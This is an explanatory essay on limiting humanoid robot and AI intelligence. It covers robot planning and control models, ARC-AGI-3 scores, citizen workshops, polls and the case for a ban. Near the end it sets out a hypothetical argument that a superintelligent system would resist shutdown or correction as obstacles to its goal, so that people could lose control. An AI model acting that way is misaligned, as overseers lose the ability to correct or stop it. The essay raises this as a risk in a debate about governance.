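# Should humanoid robots be allowed to become more intelligent than humans, and who should decide the limit?

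## What a limit on a robot's intelligence would limit

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a human body, with a head, arms and usually two legs. Companies want some humanoids for production lines and others as service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside factory production, for example in homes, hospitals or hotels. Service robots do not need a human shape, and they include disc-shaped vacuum cleaners and robotic carts that carry dirty sheets down hospital corridors. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) traces the word "robot" to a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from a term for forced labour and had his robots rebel.

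A humanoid robot's abilities come from several pieces of software, some of which may run in a data centre far from the robot, and engineers have no agreed scale for measuring its overall intelligence. A limit on that intelligence would therefore be harder to define than a moped's speed limit, which applies to one measurable quantity in one machine.

Proposals for a limit use two terms from AI research. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, is one as of autumn 2026. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and no developer has demonstrated such a system. Neither definition refers to a body, so superintelligence and humanoid robots could each exist without the other.

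### Intelligence, generality and autonomy

Everyday talk about clever machines tends to confuse intelligence with generality. For the purpose of a limit, intelligence is how well a system works out what to do to reach a goal. Generality is the range of tasks it can do this for. A chess program can beat every grandmaster, but it has very little generality and cannot even plan a shopping trip. GPT-6 Astra is far more general. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it has laid out printed circuit boards, turned digital 3D models into game-like environments and impressed a legal-software company with its legal work.

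Autonomy is how far a machine acts without a person approving each step. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, a July 2024 essay, describes two robots made by iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded. The Roomba vacuum cleaner finds its own way around a house but can only clean floors. The Packbot, a tracked military robot, had a more impressive record but less autonomy. People steered it from a distance in 2011 when it entered the wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima, opened doors and climbed staircases covered in rubble.

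The effect of a rule depends on which of these properties it restricts. Brooks also writes about driverless cars in American cities, which sometimes drove into fire scenes and stopped on top of the hoses. Firefighters could neither move the cars nor communicate with them. The cars were not smarter than the firefighters, but they had more autonomy than their intelligence could support. A limit on intelligence would, if anything, have made the problem worse, whereas a rule that let people at the scene overrule the car would have helped.

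### One instruction, from the microphone to the motors

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses three models in its current robot software, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). If a person tells a humanoid to clear the table, one model plans the task and another moves the body. The third is a compact version of the movement model that runs on the robot itself.

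The robot's microphone records the words and its cameras record the room. A limit on intelligence would not apply at this stage, because recording involves no reasoning. Sharper cameras would make the robot better informed but no more intelligent, though a legislator might still want to restrict them to protect privacy.

The words and images then go to the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"). This model has to identify the plates and cups, put the steps in order, and issue them one at a time: pick up the cup, carry it to the sink, come back for the plate. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model can also call Google Search or any other function a user defines, and it hands the movement itself to whatever lower-level model the robot has. Developers reach the planning model through Google's online services, so in such a set-up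 the planning takes place in a data centre. A robot with enough computing power on board could in principle plan locally.

Most of what people mean by a robot's intelligence is its ability to plan, so a ceiling would mainly limit planning. But such a ceiling would hardly be a rule about robots. Rachman and colleagues report that general-purpose frontier models, which were not built specially for robots, now show a striking ability to run them. If a law capped such a model's planning ability, it would also limit the model's work in an office or a laboratory. If the law applied only when the model was connected to a robot, the uncapped model would still run everywhere else, and a laptop might be more intelligent than the robot in the same house.

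Each step of the plan then goes to a robot control model, which engineers call a vision-language-action model. This is an AI model trained to turn camera images and spoken instructions into a robot's movements. For "pick up the cup", it has to produce a stream of commands for the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers, and correct them as the hand approaches. One of the hands that Gemini Robotics 2 controls has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in 22 independent ways. A ceiling at this stage would limit dexterity. Few people who worry about machines outthinking them are worried about dexterity, but limiting it could matter a good deal for safety, because a more dexterous robot can make more kinds of harmful mistakes.

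Finally, the motors convert the commands into force and speed. Their movement can injure someone however limited the robot's intelligence is, and robot safety standards concentrate on such physical hazards.

While the arm moves, the planning model also uses the video to judge whether the step has worked. SiliconANGLE reports that after a mistake the model can find the last step the robot completed correctly and resume from there instead of restarting the chore. Parada writes that the same model can detect someone coming too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. Google DeepMind has built a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures, among other things, whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The company claims that this is its safest robotics model so far. This design complicates a simple ceiling on intelligence, because the ceiling would limit the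 same model that provides some of the robot's safeguards.

### Ability that arrives overnight

The abilities lie in software, so they can change while the hardware stays the same. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) presented the previous generation, Gemini Robotics 1.5, whose planning model could already make detailed plans of many steps. Its control models moved only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table. Ten months later Gemini Robotics 2 controlled the whole body, so a humanoid could walk across a room, crouch and reach a low shelf. Skills also pass from one robot to another. Parada reports that the on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors.

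A network connection can make the change even faster. If robots send their camera images to a planning model in a data centre, the supplier can replace that model overnight, and every connected robot will plan with the new one the next morning. Nobody needs to visit the robots, and their owners may not notice until one does something it could not do before. Google has so far offered the planning model to developers and the control models to selected partners, so overnight improvement in household humanoids is still an inference, though a small one, from how the parts fit together.

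Certifying a humanoid when it is sold would therefore cover only the software it runs that day. To remain effective, a limit would have to bind the model's supplier or require a new check at every significant update. It would also have to cover teams, because the new planning model lets robots of different types divide up a job that none of them could do alone. A limit applied to each robot separately would not cover what the team can do.

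### What humanoids can do in late 2026

A humanoid robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58, according to a robotics researcher writing for Down To Earth. This speed is partly due to simulation, in which developers train such robots over millions of virtual trials before they take a physical step. Robots at the same games also fell or lurched across the finish line. The record alone is little evidence of intelligence, since a car is also faster than Bolt.

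Demonstrations of useful work have also multiplied. In July 2026 hundreds of humanoids filled the exhibition hall of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where visitors watched them box, make lattes and do laundry. *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, describes the scale as impressive and suggests that the robots still lack something closer to common sense. Later that month Google DeepMind showed Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, being asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps and put it in the bin. It can also seal a ziplock bag. Parada concedes that the robots still need to get faster, and the longest tasks she describes last several minutes.

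It is much less clear how much of this would work in a stranger's kitchen. Brooks warns that most robots in the news are laboratory demonstrations, that nobody publishes how many takes these needed, and that some videos show robots under remote control or are sped up many times. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*, points to a string of failures by humanoids outside controlled settings. Rachman and colleagues call today's versatile AI robots "glitchy", find mechanical hands far inferior to human ones and note that a strong wind can knock over a state-of-the-art humanoid. Google DeepMind lists Brady, one of the three, among the people it credits for Gemini Robotics 2, so this criticism does not come from a competitor. The researcher in Down To Earth considers the mechanical problems of humanoids largely solved. That may be fair for legs, but the people who build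 the control software disagree about hands. All of this is expert judgement and anecdote, and a measured success rate for humanoids in homes they have never seen would be better evidence.

Reliability is one measure of the gap between a demonstration and a product. In an example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9%, and another ten for each further nine. The robot in the example would then make ten mistakes a day after the first decade and one a day after the second. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind whom Rachman and colleagues quote, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years; three years ago he would have said probably not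 in his lifetime. Brooks's rule rests on his long experience rather than a data set, and he stated it two years before the whole-body models appeared. The two estimates are still fairly close, because Brooks's rule, counted from the demonstrations of 2026, gives 99.9% reliability in 2036 at the earliest, which is the end of Tan's range.

Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Even the projected figure is far below the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which repeat a single task.

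More people will soon meet a humanoid, and what they see may mislead them. Brooks's first law of robotics is that a robot's appearance sets expectations about what it can do and how smart it is. A Roomba does not look as if it could climb stairs, and it cannot. A machine with a face, two arms and ten fingers looks as if it could do roughly what a person can, but at present it cannot. Brooks is concerned with sales, since customers who feel cheated do not buy again. Appearance also matters to the question of a limit, because people may fear the mind of a humanoid that fumbles with a cup, while a far more capable model in a data centre makes no impression on them.

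### Why "more intelligent than humans" is not one line

The same AI model often outperforms people on some tasks and does worse than them on others. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls this "jagged" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people on all kinds of tasks). Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* summarises his view as superhuman performance in some domains and unreliable performance in others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. It also reports that the model could not get past the first level of a puzzle game in the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up.

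That game belongs to ARC-AGI-3, probably the most direct attempt so far to compare how people and machines cope with something new. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and reports that humans can solve all of them.

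ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, gives two headline scores, 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, passes it each new state of the game and manages its memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's internal working from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that earlier work stays available.

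ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model spends before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing only the harness raised Astra's score by about 36 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter still did far better than Astra at full effort in the Standard harness. In the left-hand column, scores did not rise steadily with effort, and the score at "none" was twice the score at low effort. Similar settings also affected GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI changed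 two of them without changing the model.

If a law had set the limit at 80% on this test, Astra would have been legal on September 3 in the Standard harness and illegal in the other. Either score can be defended. The Standard harness applies the same conditions to every developer, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But human players remember their thinking from one move to the next, so a test that removes the model's reasoning between moves imposes a handicap that no volunteer had. Live Science reports researchers' complaints that Astra's record scores depend on heavy tuning of the prompts, though ARC Prize's description suggests a narrower cause, memory. The higher score seems more relevant to a safety rule, because a company that puts a model into a robot will use the best surrounding software it has. Only the lower score is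 suitable for comparing models. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for its successor, Astra.

Astra's 99.9% score still leaves open what it does better than people. ARC Prize counted actions as well as solutions, because a player who needs fewer actions has learned faster. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines, but it didn't. People did better on cost. Human participants cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $17,332 spent on Astra's cheapest run through the set would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts.

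The answer also depends on which equipment counts as part of the machine. In a further experiment, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a model of the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. If a humanoid uses a search engine and gets help from a second robot, it is similarly unclear whether they should count as part of the machine.

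A limit set at human intelligence must also specify which humans. ARC Prize's baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, excluding anyone who gave up. A model that beats this figure has beaten a typical successful volunteer. Superintelligence, as usually defined, would have to beat the best person alive at essentially everything. A legislator could reasonably set the limit at either standard or at several points in between, and the choice would greatly change which machines it restricts.

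People disagreed about whether the same results showed that Astra had reached AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, called the results a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. Its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the world outside them. Another critic, quoted in Entrepreneur, would reserve the term for a system whose output people can trust without checking. A humanoid that gets 100 movements wrong every day falls far short of that standard, whatever model does its planning. Part of the dispute is over who may define intelligence. Partly to avoid that dispute, some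 rule-makers have preferred to use something they can measure, the computing power that goes into training a model.

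## What the public says about machines smarter than humans

Engineers and lawmakers have to define intelligence before they can limit it, but members of the public have usually given their views without a definition, either in group discussions or in opinion polls. In a group discussion, a few dozen people at most talk for an hour or more and explain their reasons. In a poll, a thousand or more people each pick an answer from a list. People in the discussions worried that machines would become more intelligent than humans, but they mainly demanded a person who could overrule the machine. By contrast, when pollsters asked Americans directly about superhuman AI, majorities wanted to delay or ban it.

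### How the discussions worked

The largest set of discussions took place in April 2019 for the SIENNA project, an EU-funded study of the ethics of new technologies. The research agency Kantar brought together 253 people for day-long workshops in Paris, Hamburg, Athens, Warsaw and Madrid. They spent two hours on AI and robots and the rest of the day on genomics and human enhancement. In groups of ten or eleven, they read handouts, talked with a moderator and could question visiting specialists. The schedule allowed seven and a half minutes for humanoid robots and fifteen minutes for everything the groups might want done about AI, robots, drones and self-driving cars. Some groups did not get through all of it.

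Kantar had planned a deliberative study, in which the same people would return after time to reflect, but the budget and schedule ruled this out. Kantar reports that nobody transcribed the recordings. Notetakers wrote down what people said, a lead moderator in each country condensed the notes, and staff in Britain combined the five country reports. Kantar describes the findings as initial reactions and warns against using them to inform decisions about regulation.

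A few months earlier the agency had run a public dialogue on robots in care for the British government. In a public dialogue, a small group of citizens hears information, questions experts and gives its views in a moderated discussion. In December 2018, 31 people took part in a week-long online forum, each for at least three hours (Ogunshakin, Roberts and Busby, 2019, *Perceptions and acceptability of use of robotics technology*). Four outside specialists joined them, including one from the trade union UNISON. To include people who lacked internet access or weren't confident online, the researchers also held four 90-minute focus groups in Nottingham and Belfast with another 31 participants.

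*Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care* (Sakowsky, 2024) describes a citizens' conference held in Potsdam, near Berlin, over three weekends between April and June 2024. The organisers invited 3,500 randomly selected residents and chose 25 of those who were willing, with a mix of ages, occupations and experience. The participants heard and questioned experts, tried out robots that might work with old people, and wrote a declaration of 20 demands, which they presented at the Federal Ministry of Health in July.

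None of these groups represents a country's population. The two Kantar projects also took place years before most people had talked to a capable AI system. They are useful because they recorded people's reasons, which polls rarely do.

### What people feared

The SIENNA participants' main worry about AI was loss of control. They expected that people who let AI help with more and more decisions would grow lazy, lose the ability to think for themselves and leave the machines in charge. A few people in Warsaw expected a "stupefying effect" on humans. If they are right, machines could overtake people without getting any smarter, because people would become less intelligent. A limit on machine intelligence would do little to prevent that, so rules on which decisions people may hand over would be more useful.

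Participants in the British online forum raised, without prompting, a more familiar version of the fear, that robots would learn more than humans and become a threat. The fear came up again when they looked at Pepper, a semi-humanoid robot. One Pepper was already working in care homes in Essex. It could adapt its conversation to what it learned about a person over time, and it analysed faces and voices to detect emotions. Some participants thought it would be good company for lonely people. Others took the same ability as a sign that robots might take over, and Ogunshakin and colleagues report strong concern about losing control of Pepper if it became more intelligent than humans.

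The researchers attribute this fear largely to films and television of the 1980s and 1990s. Younger participants and people who had dealt with real robots took it less seriously, and the researchers recommend showing the public a wider range of modern machines. Films probably explain the imagery, since participants across the two Kantar projects mentioned *Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *I, Robot*. But the origin of a fear is poor evidence about whether it is justified. Google also now sells a general-purpose AI model that can plan a robot's chores, which no company did in 2018.

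Some people in the focus groups had a better argument against the fear, which was that people make robots, so a robot can only be as harmful as its developers allow. This shifts the worry to the developers, and several SIENNA participants were already worried about them. One Greek participant was more afraid of the people operating the machines than of the machines, and a German participant pointed out that a single class of society would do the programming. Participants in all five countries asked who owns, develops and regulates AI, and some expected the people with resources to run it for their own benefit.

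Humanoid robots caused a separate kind of unease. They were the least accepted machines in the SIENNA workshops, where participants found them unnerving, artificial and pointless. "It makes my skin crawl," said a participant in Madrid, who did not want to interact so closely with a machine. Another Spanish participant would have preferred a big square robot that looked like a robot. Participants objected to deception and the loss of human contact. They thought children and vulnerable people might mistake a humanoid for a person, and they were uneasy enough about its use with children to suggest a ban.

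The British forum participants rated how comfortable they were with six robots, and their answers show that appearance and purpose can matter more than danger. They were most comfortable with a robot vacuum cleaner and an industrial arm that moves car bodies between production lines, though the arm could crush someone. They were least comfortable with Kaspar, a social companion robot that uses facial expressions and games to draw out autistic children. They disliked its empty eyes and thought its job belonged to humans. With 31 respondents the ranking is only suggestive, but it fits the SIENNA results. It suggests that a law capping the intelligence of humanoids would leave much of the public's discomfort with them in place.

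### A person with the final say

One of the SIENNA project's research questions was whether the use of each technology should be limited. That wording may have steered participants towards the limits on use that they proposed. They wanted to restrict robots to sectors such as housework and factories, and keep them out of work that depends on emotional connection. Participants in Athens wanted to ban robots from positions of authority. Those in Warsaw wanted rules at the development stage, so that nobody would design a fully autonomous car. The report records no demand to cap how intelligent a machine may become.

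Participants in all five countries insisted that a human should still be able to take over and make the final decision. They thought AI could advise a doctor, but that the doctor should decide. They also wanted a way to appeal decisions that a person made on a machine's advice. The suggestion that an app might learn about someone's life and then recommend how to vote was unpopular in every country. One Polish participant said, "I have a brain and I make decisions by myself."

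The participants first thought that a machine might have an advantage as a judge, since it would stick to the facts and have no emotional bias. As they talked, they decided that a fair verdict requires critical thinking and emotional intelligence. A human judge would notice remorse, or take into account that a woman who had killed her husband was a mother of three whom he had abused. Yet the participants did not want machines to be given emotional intelligence. This was the closest they came to setting a limit on machines' abilities, and it applied to feelings rather than reasoning. They were content for machines to outperform people at speed, precision and handling large amounts of information.

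Some of them also allowed an exception to human control for a fully autonomous car if it made safer decisions than a driver, because panic and tiredness distort human judgement. Someone could make the same case for autonomy in an operating theatre once the machine's record is good enough.

The British participants' views depended on five factors, which Ogunshakin and colleagues set out:

- the robot's level of autonomy, and whether it needs human intervention;
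- its appearance, and whether it looks human;
- its purpose, and whether people understand why someone is developing it;
- how severe a malfunction could be;
- people's own experience of robots and their benefits.

Intelligence is not on the list, although the fear of it came up repeatedly. The factors could also offset one another, and for these participants human control could make up for a good deal of danger. A surgical robot can kill a patient if it fails, yet they ranked it as the most important of four care robots to develop. The surgeon's constant control of the robot reassured them. A hospital robot that delivers drugs on its own ranked second, and people worried that it would bring the wrong medicine to the wrong bed.

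The Potsdam conference reached a similar position after three weekends, in more practical detail. The participants declared that robots may support human carers but must never replace them. Nobody should have to accept a robot, and people should be able to record their wishes in a legally secure form, such as a living will. If someone in need of care might mistake a humanlike robot for a person, staff should use it only under supervision. The participants also wanted lawmakers to close a gap in strict liability, which makes someone pay for damage without proof of fault. The last of their 20 demands is that social robots with AI that keeps learning always remain controllable.

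These citizens called the further development of social robotics in care necessary and wanted health and care insurance to pay for it. The organisers had asked them about responsible use in old people's care, so their silence about superintelligence is not evidence that they would accept it. It is still striking that the group with the most time, the best access to experts and some hands-on experience asked for control without asking for a limit on the robots' abilities.

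Giving a person the final say is useful only if that person can judge the machine's advice. This is easy with a robot that makes beds, but would be much harder with a system whose reasoning the person cannot follow. The SIENNA participants preferred this safeguard, yet they also predicted that people would come to rely on AI so heavily that they could no longer think for themselves, which would leave them unable to judge its advice.

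### Whether people expect machines to overtake them

Since January 2021, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans about robot intelligence roughly every six months. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) quotes the question: "Which one, if any, of the following statements do you most agree with?" Respondents can answer that most robots "have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans", that robots will be able to do so in the future, or that they never will. They can also pick "None of these" or "Don't know". YouGov had completed eleven waves by the end of 2025, each with 1,001 to 1,085 adults. The series is valuable because, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* (2026) points out, most surveys about AI are single snapshots.

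YouGov runs the same kind of tracker in Britain, with about 2,000 adults a wave (*How intelligent Brits think robots are*). TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports that in October 2023, 50% believed robots will be able to develop higher levels of intelligence, 19% believed the opposite and 18% did not know. In an earlier YouGov survey in Britain, 38% expected robots to overtake humans in time, 20% doubted it, and 21% thought robots already had. The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with any definition of superintelligence, but many of those respondents were probably thinking of calculation or memory, in which machines passed people long ago.

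The tracker measures whether people expect robots to become more intelligent, but not whether they want it. Someone who expects it may welcome or dread it, so the 50% figure doesn't show support for a limit or opposition to one.

Other wordings produce very different forecasts. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 US adults, in a poll for Yahoo, how likely various statements were. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better without ever overtaking human intelligence. Yet the research company Public First found that 55% of Americans believed an AI would reach human level by the end of the 2030s, and that they expected it to be significantly more intelligent a decade later. Unless the samples differed a great deal, some people must hold both views. People asked about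 likelihood can call a future "somewhat likely" and then say the same about its opposite, whereas the tracker makes them choose.

Americans also disagree about whether AI already thinks better than people. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* asked 1,110 US adult citizens between 16 and 20 July 2026 whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% answered better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so "better" and "worse" are effectively tied. AI did worse in a survey for The Economist seven weeks earlier (YouGov, 2026), in which only 21% of adults under 45 and 14% of older adults rated it better than humans at reasoning and thinking. The July comparison with "the average person" may have set an easier standard for AI, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since 33% of the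 July respondents also rated AI above people at questions that require complex reasoning.

The July answers also depended heavily on which humans the question named. Respondents who rated AI the better thinker outnumbered those who rated it worse by 45 points when the comparison was with a toddler and by 27 points when it was with a high school student. The gap was one point for a college professor. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only person on the list whom more respondents rated above AI than below it. More people also rated AI above themselves than below. Party loyalty affected the other comparisons. Democrats in particular rated AI above Donald Trump, so some of these answers express dislike of the person rather than an estimate of intelligence.

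Questions about specific jobs produce more detailed answers. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how AI compares now, and will compare in a decade, with people who do various things professionally. Each respondent was asked about 15 abilities chosen at random from 22. The table combines the shares who answered "much better" and "somewhat better", and likewise for "worse".

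| Ability | Better than people now | Worse than people now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 48% | 21% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% |

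The right-hand column is surprisingly close to the left-hand one. Few Americans expect AI to outperform professionals at a particular job within ten years, even though majorities expect human-level AI when asked about it in general. The bottom rows also match what the Europeans said about judges in 2019. In the same survey, 64% trusted AI "not much" or "not at all" to make ethical decisions. People may therefore want a human in charge because they think the machine would do the job badly, and if so, their view could change as machines improve. Those who want a human in charge on principle, like the Greek participant who said "I refuse to be judged by a machine," would keep that view however good the machine became.

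### Regulate, delay or ban

The most mildly worded question drew the largest majority. When YouGov asked in its April survey whether AI should be more or less regulated overall, 75% wanted more regulation (48% much more, 27% somewhat more) and only 4% wanted less. The question did not mention superhuman AI, any particular rule or any cost, so a respondent who wants labels on fake videos and one who wants to close the laboratories could both have chosen "much more regulated".

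The Future of Life Institute (2025) put a more demanding choice to 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published later that October. It reports that 64% opposed building superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes people who would welcome superintelligence once it is proven safe, people who believe such proof is impossible, so that waiting for it amounts to a permanent ban, and people who would reject the technology even with proof. An official who wanted a testing regime and a campaigner who wanted a prohibition could therefore both cite the figure, which also leaves open who would judge the proof.

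Support is almost as high when people are asked directly about a ban. In the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, 63% of US adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The three polls suggest that support drops by about ten percentage points, less than one might expect, between a vague wish for more rules and a measure that would close off a whole line of research. This may mean that people really do want strong limits, or that they are expressing the same unease whichever question they are asked.

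The comparison is rough because the three surveys differ in year, method and sponsor as well as in wording. A clean test would split one sample randomly into thirds and give each third a different wording. The published margins of error cover the chance of drawing an unusual sample, not the effect of wording. The Future of Life Institute's stated margin of 2.2 percentage points matches the usual formula for 2,000 people, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 2,000), and would be the same if the question were badly slanted.

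Responses to statements that people can simply agree with are particularly unreliable. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", while 65.9% agreed that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". A campaigner could cite the first result to support a limit, and a company could cite the second to oppose one. The two beliefs are compatible, but a government would have to weigh them against each other, which respondents did not have to do. Respondents did not agree with everything, however, as only 39.7% thought that AI in science would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't.

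The same thing happened in the survey for The Economist, in which YouGov showed people five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, without saying that they came from Pope Leo XIV and from prominent AI leaders and critics. Majorities agreed with most of them. The pope's statement that AI lacks the ability to know what love, work, friendship or responsibility are drew the most agreement, at 83%. The SIENNA participants similarly thought feelings distinctly human.

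Repeating a question with fixed wording at least shows the direction of opinion. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults and found that half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In Pew's series, the concerned share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since. Americans' concern therefore rose in the first months after the release of ChatGPT, a product they could try for themselves. This is some evidence against the advice that exposure to modern technology will calm the public, although a chatbot is not a robot, and vacuum cleaners had reassured the British participants. Quinnipiac University (2026) found the same balance of concern and excitement in a national poll released on 30 March 2026, in which a slight majority also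 said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

None of these polls included a question about limiting the intelligence of humanoid robots. Their questions about limits covered AI in general, and those about robots covered forecasts or purchases. Public First (2025), for example, found that Americans were open in theory to a household robot that helps with chores but unwilling to pay much for one. People who support a ban on superhuman AI might also want it to cover a humanoid with a superhuman planning model, or they might just as easily regard a helpful robot in the kitchen as a different matter.

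### Whom people would trust with the decision

The SIENNA participants widely expected government to lead in making the rules. They said many others should share the work, including the EU, the United Nations, inventors, manufacturers and the companies that use the machines. Some wanted global rules. They also proposed standing commissions, perhaps made up of experts, legislators and ordinary citizens, to discuss new systems while developers were still working on them. This would help address their doubt that regulation could keep up with the technology. In Hamburg, though, some worried that EU rules would slow Europe down while other countries carried on.

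British participants were much warier of government as a developer and user of robots. When Ogunshakin and colleagues asked which organisations they were comfortable to see in that role, they were more comfortable with hospitals and care homes than with governments. People suspected that a government might use robots to advance a political agenda or force them on patients. A person can want the state to write the rules and still not want it to own the robots, so a state that both limited machine intelligence and built the most capable machines would face support for the first role and suspicion of the second.

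In an older survey by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, 50% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop and manage AI in the public's interest, and 49% had it in the US military. Technology companies other than Facebook ranked lower, and the federal government, state governments and the UN lower still. Americans thus had more confidence in two institutions with hardly any power to regulate companies than in the ones that have that power. However, the question covered both developing and managing AI, so some respondents may have trusted an institution's technical skill without trusting its right to set limits for everyone else.

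In April 2026, YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. The idea had 31% support and 40% opposition, and 30% were not sure, far more than the 11% who were unsure about regulation in general. Americans want more rules, but many have no settled view on which level of government should write them.

### The countries missing from the evidence

Nearly all these opinions come from the United States, Britain and five European Union countries. The SIENNA consortium regretted that the five countries it chose lacked religious variety, since three are mainly Catholic and Greece is mainly Orthodox. The workshops took place in large cities, with as few as three participants in each from more rural areas.

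The one result from farther away comes from a YouGov survey in the United Arab Emirates, which a radio station's website summarised under the title *How comfortable are you working with a robot*. A third of residents believed that robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, compared with 21% in the earlier British survey. Three in five could imagine befriending a robot one day, and 34% were relaxed about having one as a boss, whereas the Europeans in the SIENNA workshops had objected to robots as companions and as authorities. One brief summary is not enough to establish a regional difference, and YouGov did not ask about a limit on robot intelligence.

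None of the polls or discussions described here asked people in China, Japan, South Korea or India whether machines should be allowed to become smarter than humans. This gap matters most for East Asia. The large displays of humanoids in the summer of 2026 took place in Shanghai and Beijing, and some of the British participants already regarded Japan as ahead of their own country in robotics. A worldwide limit would bind the countries that were not polled too, and an American majority for a ban does not show what their citizens would accept.

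## The arguments for and against a limit

The arguments made in 2026 are mostly about superintelligence, but they also apply to humanoid robots, because an AI model plans a robot's actions. Andrea Miotti argues for a limit in a September 2026 article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to keep humans in control of advanced AI. He wants governments to prohibit fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control, but not to restrict AI in general, which he considers vital for defence and science. He had already called for a treaty in the online magazine Persuasion, and in July a veteran of the computer industry replied there that such fears misrepresent what AI is and does.

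### Whether people could still correct the machine

The argument about control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot yet make sure that an AI system pursues only what people want, by means that people would accept.
2. Whatever goal the system has, a shutdown or a correction would usually get in the way of it.
3. A superintelligent system would plan better than the people who try to shut it down or correct it.
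4. Therefore, people who build such a system may lose control of it for good.

The second premise doesn't require software to have a survival instinct. A humanoid robot whose goal is to clear a table can't do so once someone has switched it off, so a good enough planner would treat the switch as an obstacle, like a chair in its path. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore calls it a misconception that misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would have to be conscious to be a threat.

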